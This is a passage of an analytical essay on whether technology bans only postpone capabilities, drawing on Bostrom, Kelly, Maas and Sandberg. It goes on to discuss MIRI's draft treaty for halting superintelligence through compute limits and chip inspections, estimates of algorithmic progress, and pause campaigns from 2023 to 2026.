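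Bostrom expected a neglected capability to arrive either by an indirect route or once better instruments and general knowledge had made the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort was enough. Embryo editing fits this well. CRISPR came out of research on how bacteria resist viruses, and within six years one team could use it to produce gene-edited babies against the wishes of its profession. Uranium enrichment fits less well because, after eighty years of progress in the surrounding fields, it still takes an industrial plant, although a smaller one than in 1945.

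Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might never develop the one technology that provides it, even though they could and research continues elsewhere. Bill Joy's relinquishment, if it succeeded, would be an example of the second. Kaczynski wanted to end research altogether, which would violate Bostrom's condition that it continue.

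The conjecture has no deadline, so the absence of a capability cannot refute it. If nobody had made mirror bacteria after four hundred years, a believer could still say that somebody eventually would. But evidence can count against Bostrom's reasons for the conjecture. If a forbidden capability stayed just as hard to develop for generations while other technology advanced, the idea that general progress eventually makes everything easy would be less plausible.

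Evidence that early accidents permanently shape technology would also count against the view that bans only postpone it. *Are technologies inevitable* argues that the number of possible technologies is probably enormous, that inventors have explored them haphazardly, and that whichever technology gets an early lead tends to keep it. But it also argues that the useful ones may be few, and that scientists can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. The many cases of people independently making the same discovery support this second argument, though they mostly involve inventions that nobody was trying to prevent.

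Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a later chapter from Oxford, concedes that Bostrom's conjecture cannot be strictly true. A machine with 100 parts, each chosen from ten kinds, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible designs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so people will never build most of them. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting and cares instead about whether an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability that somebody in it wanted. The claim that it could is weaker than Bostrom's, because it would still hold if a society lost all interest in a weapon and never had it.

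Sandberg's examples are Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine with an airscrew, Charles Babbage's mechanical computer and J. B. S. Haldane's 1923 predictions about genetic engineering, all of which people more or less achieved later. A fair test would also include ideas that no one has achieved, such as Langer's household reactor, which still doesn't exist after 86 years.

A better argument for his view is the "unilateralist's curse", which applies when a single actor can bring something about alone. Suppose that developing some technology would be a mistake, and that each of *n* independent groups has a 1 percent chance of misjudging this and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent for ten groups, 63 percent for 100 and more than 99 percent for 500. Groups can reduce the danger by sharing what they know before anyone acts. The curse is also much weaker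 for something like a nuclear plant, because a company that misjudges the risks still needs lenders, suppliers and a licence.

### Changing the order of arrival

Someone who accepts the conjecture can still care about when a capability arrives and what arrives before it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before the weapons they would have to stop.

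A ban that only postpones a dangerous technology can still reduce risk if it allows more time to develop a defence. Suppose that the technology is 15 years away and the defence is 30 years away, so the world will be exposed for 15 years. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent in each exposed year, the total risk is about 14 percent. A ban that delays the technology by ten years cuts the exposure to five years and the risk to about 5 percent. If researchers also finish the defence five years early, there is no exposure.

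But the ban achieves nothing if it delays the defence by the same ten years. This can easily happen in biology, where vaccine developers often need to study dangerous microbes.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that governments and charities consider the idea when they fund research. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, describes three kinds of technology they could support. The first makes the dangerous technology safer, as code locks did for American nuclear weapons. The second protects people without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does. The third does the same job with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

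Sandberg would rather speed up safer technologies than ban dangerous ones. Scientists welcome new grants and fight cuts. The unilateralist's curse also becomes an advantage here, because a good project needs only one funder to see its value. He cites solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped. The decline is encouraging, but it took decades of persistent support.

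The harder problem is knowing which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks people can judge better when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with the energy of a nuclear reaction, or when the technology improves in small steps. He expects the policy to fail in contests where one side's gain is another's loss. The policy also partly depends on whether bans work, since half of it is delaying dangerous technology.

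### Kelly's thousand years of prohibitions

Bostrom offered his conjecture without surveying past bans. Kevin Kelly conducted such a survey with Michele McGinnis in 2004. In *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium, 2006), he reported on about 40 large-scale prohibitions of technology, all he could find from the previous 1,000 years. He counted only official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a culture or a religious group.

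Kelly concluded that "prohibitions are in effect postponements" after plotting how long each ban had lasted against the year it began. The longest bans, of up to 300 years, began centuries ago, and the recent ones were short. He argued that this was because bans last about as long as a technology takes to become obsolete, and technologies now become obsolete faster.

This explanation weakens the case for bans less than Kelly supposed. If a country bans a machine until nobody wants it, the ban has kept the machine out for its whole useful life. The ban has failed only if the machine's successor does the same harm. To show that successors do, Kelly would have had to follow capabilities, as Bostrom does, instead of particular machines.

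Kelly (2010) also argued in *What Technology Wants* that a technology banned in one place thrives in another. In 1299, for example, Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals, while the rest of Italy adopted them. He noted that some countries had more recently banned genetically modified crops or nuclear power, yet both were still growing worldwide. The reduction in nuclear warheads seemed to him the only worldwide relinquishment that was working, but he overlooked the phase-out of CFCs.

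Instead of prohibiting a technology, Kelly proposes finding a better use for it. DDT did great damage when farmers sprayed it on cotton fields, but small amounts on the walls of houses protect people from malaria. This approach is sensible, but someone still has to stop farmers from spraying their fields, which the American government did with a ban in 1972.

### Why the durations would shrink anyway

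Kelly's chart "includes only prohibitions that have concluded", so the recent bans on it had to be short. A ban that began in 1984 could have lasted at most 20 years by the time he collected his data, and he left it out if it was still in force.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that bans have never changed, and that in every century each ban has had a steady 2 percent chance of ending in any year. Bans then last 50 years on average. Among those that began *a* years before somebody draws up the list, the ones that have already ended lasted on average

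50 − *a*/(e^(0.02*a*) − 1) years.

| Years since the bans began | Share that have ended | Average length of those that have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 9 years |
| 50 | 63% | 21 years |
| 100 | 86% | 34 years |
| 200 | 98% | 46 years |
| 500 | Almost all | 50 years |

A chart of ended bans would show the average length falling from 50 years to 9 over the five centuries, even though nothing about bans had changed.

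Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it by counting the survivors' years too. Of 100 bans that began 20 years ago, about 33 would have ended, after an average of 9.3 years, for a total of 307 years in force. The other 67 would have been in force for 20 years each, or 1,340 years in total. Dividing the combined 1,647 years by the 33 endings gives 50 years, the true average.

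None of this proves Kelly wrong about the trend. If bans had always lasted 50 years on average, only about 2 in 100 would have lasted 200 years, yet he reports that several out of 40 did. But historians are more likely to notice a medieval ban that lasted centuries than one that people forgot after five years.

A proper test of Kelly's claim would compare bans from different periods at the same age, for example by the share still in force after 20 years. The American ban on supersonic flight over land and the Biological Weapons Convention were both more than 30 years old when he gathered his data, but neither could have appeared on his chart because neither had ended.

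### The cases behind the chart

The oldest and longest bans affect the slope most, and they are among the most doubtful. Kelly puts the length of Japan's gun ban at one century in his 2006 post and at three in his book, which uses the same research. Either way, Japanese villagers kept their guns. He also counts three centuries without exploration ships in Ming China, although private merchants continued to sail. Sandberg calls the content, length and effect of China's sea bans "highly debatable", and has similar doubts about the supposed Ottoman ban on printing, which is often cited.

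Some of Kelly's other cases are also weak. The Second Lateran Council banned the crossbow in 1139, and Kelly's book counts this as a 50-year ban. But he also quotes the historian David Bachrach, who says that such bans were "not at all effective" and that the crossbow remained the leading hand-held missile weapon. Kelly also lists bathtubs among widely banned inventions, without saying where they were banned. The best-known story of a bathtub ban, in which Boston outlawed bathing in 1845 except on medical advice, comes from a hoax that the journalist H. L. Mencken published in 1917.

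Kelly's work is hard to check because he published the chart and some examples but no table of all 40 cases with their dates. He admitted that it was much harder to tell whether bans worked while they lasted. A ban may have lasted a long time only because nobody bothered to repeal it, so its length doesn't show that it worked.

### Counting restraint instead

Matthijs Maas began from the opposite suspicion. His essay *Paths Untaken* argued that people forget the weapons nobody built. He has a working list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In some, one actor held back alone, while in others several actors coordinated or an outsider forced the decision. He rates how strong each restraint was and how much it could teach people about advanced AI, but says the ratings are subjective and many cases need much more investigation.

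His list is four times as long as Kelly's, largely because it includes cancelled projects and delays as well as official bans. This makes it more complete, but for each case we then need to know whether anyone still wanted the technology. In Project Westford, for example, the United States launched hundreds of millions of copper needles in 1963 to form an orbiting belt that reflected radio signals. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. In other cases it is unclear whether the technology would have worked. American scientists tested Project Excalibur, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and disagreed about whether the results were real.

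According to Maas, it was easier for a state to hold back alone when development would have been long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the project, or when the public disliked it.

Few cases have passed AI Impacts' stricter test for resisted temptations. Its catalogue *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, contains three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. It lists about a dozen more as "plausible" but not investigated, ranging from airships and fracking to dietary rules.

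It is unclear who could have collected the value in these cases, and the estimates of its size are very rough. The catalogue estimates that challenge trials for Covid vaccines would have saved 100,000 to a million lives, while Korzekwa had written a few months earlier of "many thousands". The start of a case can also be unclear. The catalogue dates resistance to geoengineering from either 1974, when somebody proposed geoengineering, or 2006, when Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on studying it.

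A larger problem is how the project finds its cases. The researchers brainstorm, ask other people and search the literature for technologies that somebody resisted, then pick a promising one to study. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody is collecting the cases where it failed.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace used a similar list to argue that restraint is ordinary. She was answering people who feared advanced AI but dismissed any attempt to slow it as hopeless. She named about ten areas where worries about safety or ethics seemed to have greatly slowed valuable work. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

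She also thought the economic pressure to develop technology was weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin shows that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for years, but it is poor evidence of restraint because nobody was deliberately holding back. Chemists had also tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s and failed.

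These collections overlap, so they are not three independent findings. Grace published her essay through AI Impacts and took some of her examples from Maas's list and some suggestions from the language model GPT-3. She presented her list as a set of guesses.

Her answer to the claim that bans only postpone does not depend on the list. She observed that people tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all. Even one extra year gives everyone time to do safety research, change their minds or reach an agreement that was impossible before. She also suspected that regulation and public distaste often delay things by much more than a year or two. So even if Kelly is right that every ban ends, he could be wrong to call prohibition futile.

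### What a fair count would need

Sandberg's list comes closest to being balanced because it includes failures as well as successes. Members of the US Congress introduced bills against the phonograph and the video recorder, and most came to nothing. In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but computer code crossed borders too easily. Canada did ban margarine from 1886 to 1949, mainly to please dairy farmers.

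A 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people is one of the successes. The Red Cross welcomed it as the first ban since 1868 on a militarily useful weapon that no army had yet used in battle. Countries have since developed lasers that dazzle soldiers or disable sensors, which may partly get around the protocol. Most countries also banned human cloning with little difficulty, because hardly anyone wanted it.

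Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when there is a single point at which to enforce the rules. A 2006 American law used such a point when it stopped banks from handling payments to gambling websites, which held back the industry without outlawing online gambling. He adds that bans restrain research and business more than criminals, and that none has been completely effective. These conclusions are plausible, but he chose his examples to illustrate patterns, so we can't tell from them how often the patterns hold.

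To do that, a researcher would have to choose the cases without knowing how they turned out. One way would be to take every technology that a national parliament or a UN body formally considered banning between, say, 1900 and 2000, and follow each one to the present. The researcher would include proposals that failed at once and count bans still in force as unfinished.

The researcher would need to record how long a ban stayed in law separately from its effect, which they could estimate from sales, tests or use in similar countries without a ban. Each case would also need evidence from the time that engineers could have made the technology work and that somebody expected to gain from it. Two researchers should judge this evidence independently, because the judgment depends heavily on opinion. They would also need to count national and worldwide bans separately.

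The work would be slow, but most of the evidence is in public archives. The count would probably still include few technologies that several rivals badly wanted and could almost build, because governments have seldom tried to ban such technologies before anyone had them.

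## What a halt to advanced AI would have to control

Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. None has succeeded yet, so a ban now would come before the technology exists. The most detailed plans for such a ban come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. Their plans start with controlling computer chips.

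### Why the plans start with chips

A company trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

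People can copy algorithms and data and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that this makes chips a good point of control. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which uses so much power that it is easy to detect. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, and inspectors can count them and measure what they can do. A handful of companies also dominate the main steps in making them.

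Training a leading AI model still takes a data center full of scarce chips, so in this respect it is more like enriching uranium than like the technologies Bill Joy feared.

A few companies own most of the machines. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the total is so large that even a small untracked share would matter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, was running at that time. MIRI's plan would forbid almost all training above 10²⁴ operations. One percent of those chips, working together at the efficiency that MIRI's researchers assume, could perform that many operations in under two hours.

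### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits compute:

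| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The ban would start slightly below DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and people could keep using them.

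To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

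Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. But China is developing its own supply chain. Members would need special permission to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

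Inside the data centres, inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. Scher and colleagues think that reliable monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away, so inspectors would have to be on site at first. If they could not be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

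The most controversial part is a limit on research. The draft would forbid or supervise work on better general training methods, on training outside monitored sites and on better AI chips, while allowing narrow applications such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues call such limits "normally a bad idea" but think this one necessary, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more compute. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers might still escape notice.

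A member that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection of a particular site within 24 hours, but the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously. As long as the United States and China were on the council, each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both could rely on their own intelligence agencies instead, but most smaller members could not. Those members would also have to accept amendments they could not vote on.

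Members would normally respond to violations with sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage or seize the chips or bomb the data centre, even in a country that had never joined, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear plants as precedents. The threat is much more believable against a country like Iran than against the United States or China, which could answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons. Between those two, the agreement would depend mostly on each government believing that superintelligence would be a disaster for its own country.

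A member could leave with a year's notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after researchers have spent years solving problems of AI control and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They leave the details open, as the organisers of the 2015 summit on embryo editing did. Since the council decides by consensus, either leading power could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

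### How governments could lose the option

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but they acknowledged the political will did not exist. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, identified fifteen developments that could make such a plan unworkable by the time governments wanted it, and rated how easily governments could reverse each.

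Several developments could make a halt harder to impose or enforce. Smugglers and ordinary sellers may spread chips among so many owners that governments can no longer find enough of them, and states that expect a ban may stockpile chips. Better algorithms, or a new kind of AI that needs far less training, would weaken a limit on computing power. A company might also train or release a model that is already too dangerous. The economy may come to depend on AI so heavily that voters oppose any restriction, AI companies may gain more political influence, or the major powers may refuse inspections.

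Barnett considers the last two reversible, the spread of hardware difficult to reverse, and better algorithms and dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. Once an algorithm is published, no government can make researchers everywhere forget it. Politics is the most obvious obstacle today, but governments have accepted intrusive inspections before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their nuclear missiles.

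He argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. That argument could justify restrictions at almost any stage, because the uncertainty never goes away. It is more persuasive for the steps he recommends now, which are fairly cheap and would not stop anyone from training a model. They include keeping track of chips, limiting chip factories to a few countries, and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

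### How long a compute limit would last

Suppose a dangerous model needs *R* times as much compute as an agreement allows, and better methods divide the amount needed by *g* every year. After *t* years the model needs *R*/*g*ᵗ times the limit. The limit fails when this reaches 1, which happens after

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

If *R* is 100, the results are:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the limit fails |
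|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

At threefold a year, setting the initial limit 100 times lower would add only 4.2 years. The coalition could instead keep lowering the limit, but within 4.2 years it would have to ban everything above 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in the draft.

The search for hardware would also have to widen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at the same rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. If this continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main reason for restricting research.

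The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, one of the draft's main authors, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. For a series of scores on an index of AI tests, Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach each score fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was almost 60-fold.

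Results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and a critic said this wide range showed the method was unreliable. Scher answered that even the lower results were mostly above threefold. Scher's overall forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a true figure between 2 and 200.

Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a level of ability that somebody has already reached. This is probably faster than progress at the frontier, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a stronger one. The relevant rate therefore depends on when the halt begins. If it begins before anyone has built a dangerous model, developers have nothing to catch up with, and the limit should last longer than the 60-fold figure implies.

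Poor data accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Companies often don't publish their training compute, and developers may tune models to do well on the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found that the training compute needed for a given capability fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but it calls this method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. It attributes much of the improvement to better training data.

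*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that algorithms improve at the same rate for everyone. Ho and others had found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new techniques and combined the results with published estimates, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. The larger of the two was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

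If they are right, a cap on compute would also slow the measured progress in algorithms, because developers could no longer get larger gains by training larger models. This is the best reason to think a limit might last longer than the table suggests. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from very small models to runs of about 10²³ FLOP. The draft would allow runs ten times larger, so developers could still use all the gains the study describes. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily.

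### Why a trained model is harder to contain

These calculations assume that nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. According to *The Closing Window*, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a finished copy can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Companies routinely make many copies during training, and nobody has found a way for a company to prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. When South Africa dismantled its bombs, it could let inspectors account for the uranium, but a company that deletes a model has nothing comparable to show them.

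Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters and check what people were doing with them. If its developer had published the weights, this would probably be impossible. If a model could do AI research, anyone running it could improve the algorithms, so limits on human researchers would no longer be enough.

In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to such research. That judgement is out of date, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research. A halt that began now would probably require monitoring how people use some existing models, which the draft was meant to make unnecessary.

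### The alternatives to a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a halt with three other courses. In a "US National Project", the American government would race to build advanced AI first and use it to control development everywhere else. Under light regulation, private companies would continue much as they do now. In the last, countries would slow one another down by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rated the risks of each:

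| Course | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements and depend on the belief that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Someone who thought control was easier would see less risk in the first column. The low rating for risk of war under a halt seems optimistic, since the plan allows airstrikes on countries that break it.

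Governments can also choose measures well short of a halt. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show that a powerful model was safe to get permission to train or release it. Regulators' tendency to refuse permission would then favour caution. But safety tests can miss important abilities, and one country's licensing requirement does not bind companies in another.

Export controls deny rival countries advanced chips or the machines for making them. They slow the rivals but not the country that imposes them, so they may do more to preserve its lead than to reduce the danger. They make chips easier to track if governments later agree to a halt, but they also encourage rivals to build their own chip industries, which over time would weaken the control over chips that a halt relies on.

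Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause and requires little monitoring. It works best when the harm is smaller than the developer's assets. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion, which gives it far too little reason to be careful. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction.

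A pacing rule would allow AI to advance, but more slowly. Suppose the rule cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to twofold a year while algorithms continued to improve threefold. If the two effects multiply, combined growth would fall from 15-fold to sixfold a year, and two years of progress would take about three. The extra year could be valuable for safety research. But *The Closing Window* points out that verifying other countries' compliance would require much the same monitoring as a halt.

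### Would a lasting halt need a police state?

The AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose have objected that a lasting halt would need something like a world police state. If some countries made AI research illegal, it could move to others. As algorithms improved, people might eventually be able to build dangerous AI on a personal computer, and governments would then have to watch everyone. Belrose thought a global government with that much power would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

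Scher and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their system of chip monitoring and researcher interviews, but argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because superintelligence under human control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This argument is strong only for someone who expects superintelligence soon and doubts that many groups would share it.

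Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied resisted technologies, doubts that a halt would need a police state. He points to the American nuclear industry, which stalled for decades after 1978 because regulators made new plants uneconomical, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone in 1978 who knew the stall was coming, he notes, might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government. Heninger also argues that when regulation destroys a centre of innovation, the work usually doesn't move elsewhere. He expects that algorithms would improve much more slowly during a long halt, because investors and talented researchers would go into other fields.

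Most of Heninger's evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, and he admits that there is far less for pauses of 1,000 years. Matthew Barnett has suggested that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause by gradually tightening regulation, so part of their disagreement is about how long a halt needs to last. Heninger also doubts that a police state would survive for 1,000 years, because each generation would have to believe it was worth keeping.

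Nuclear power is a weaker precedent than it looks, because reactors became more expensive as regulation increased, whereas a banned AI model could become cheaper to train every year. For a compute limit with a 100-fold margin to last 50 years, the compute needed to train such a model would have to fall by less than 9 percent a year. At the threefold rate, it falls by 67 percent a year. If Heninger is right that progress would nearly stop once the funding was gone, ordinary regulation might be enough. If not, governments would have to choose between very intrusive monitoring and letting the halt fail.

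### How AI compares with earlier cases

AI training has some of the features that made other technologies easier to restrain. It needs large, visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, and it depends on a few suppliers, as refrigerators once depended on the makers of CFCs. Advanced AI also has a partial substitute, since under MIRI's draft people could still use most existing models and develop specialised ones, much as chemists can make mirror proteins without making mirror bacteria.

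The comparison with nuclear weapons fails as AI methods improve, because developers can then train an equally capable model with less computing power. No discovery since 1945 has let a country build a bomb with a thousandth of the plutonium, so inspectors can still look for much the same amount. A trained model, unlike a bomb, can also be copied at almost no cost.

AI is also much more profitable than most technologies that societies have given up. Military rivalry gives governments another reason to develop it, and they can't ban the chips it runs on as they banned CFCs, because those chips also do a great deal of harmless work. Supporters of a halt have to persuade governments to give up profits and military advantages because of a disaster that has not happened, and the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

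## Attempts to halt AI by politics, 2023 to 2026

MIRI's draft treaty is useless unless governments want to sign it. Since 2023, campaigners have taken the case for some kind of halt to the public, companies, legislators, courts and town councils. By early December 2026 they had not stopped any leading company from training more capable models. The American government forced two finished models out of use for almost three weeks that summer, but its reasons had little to do with the campaign.

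### Two open letters

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI company to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted all the main developers to take part, outsiders to be able to check that they had paused, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) pointed out that companies could keep selling existing systems and carry on with other AI research.

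More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI.

Paul Berg's committee had also asked for a short stop in its 1974 letter, and biologists complied. But the committee included the people best placed to do the experiments, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter. The signers also allowed only six months for developers and outside experts to agree on rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They cited human cloning, germline editing, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents, but few companies had expected to make much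 money from any of these.

Some AI researchers disliked the letter too. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, thought the letter neglected harm that AI was already doing.

That May, the three company heads did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it included no specific demands of them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited this warning less than two weeks later when he proposed international measures on AI. Such appeals could get world leaders' attention within days, but they gave no company a reason to stop while its rivals continued.

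In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Signatures passed 50,000 within weeks and reached 134,015 by August 2026.

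The wording probably helped attract such a mixed group. Much like the 2015 summit's position on embryo editing, the statement sets no date and names nobody to judge whether the two conditions have been met. Signers could also disagree about what they had signed. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. But requiring proof of safety has the same effect as a ban if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.

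### What the companies offered

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The temptation to do so fits the payoff model described earlier, in which a party that halts alone still suffers the harm and also falls behind. The change also shows how weak voluntary promises are, since Anthropic could withdraw its own with no penalty except to its reputation.

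The company did suffer some of that penalty. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

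Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct words in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

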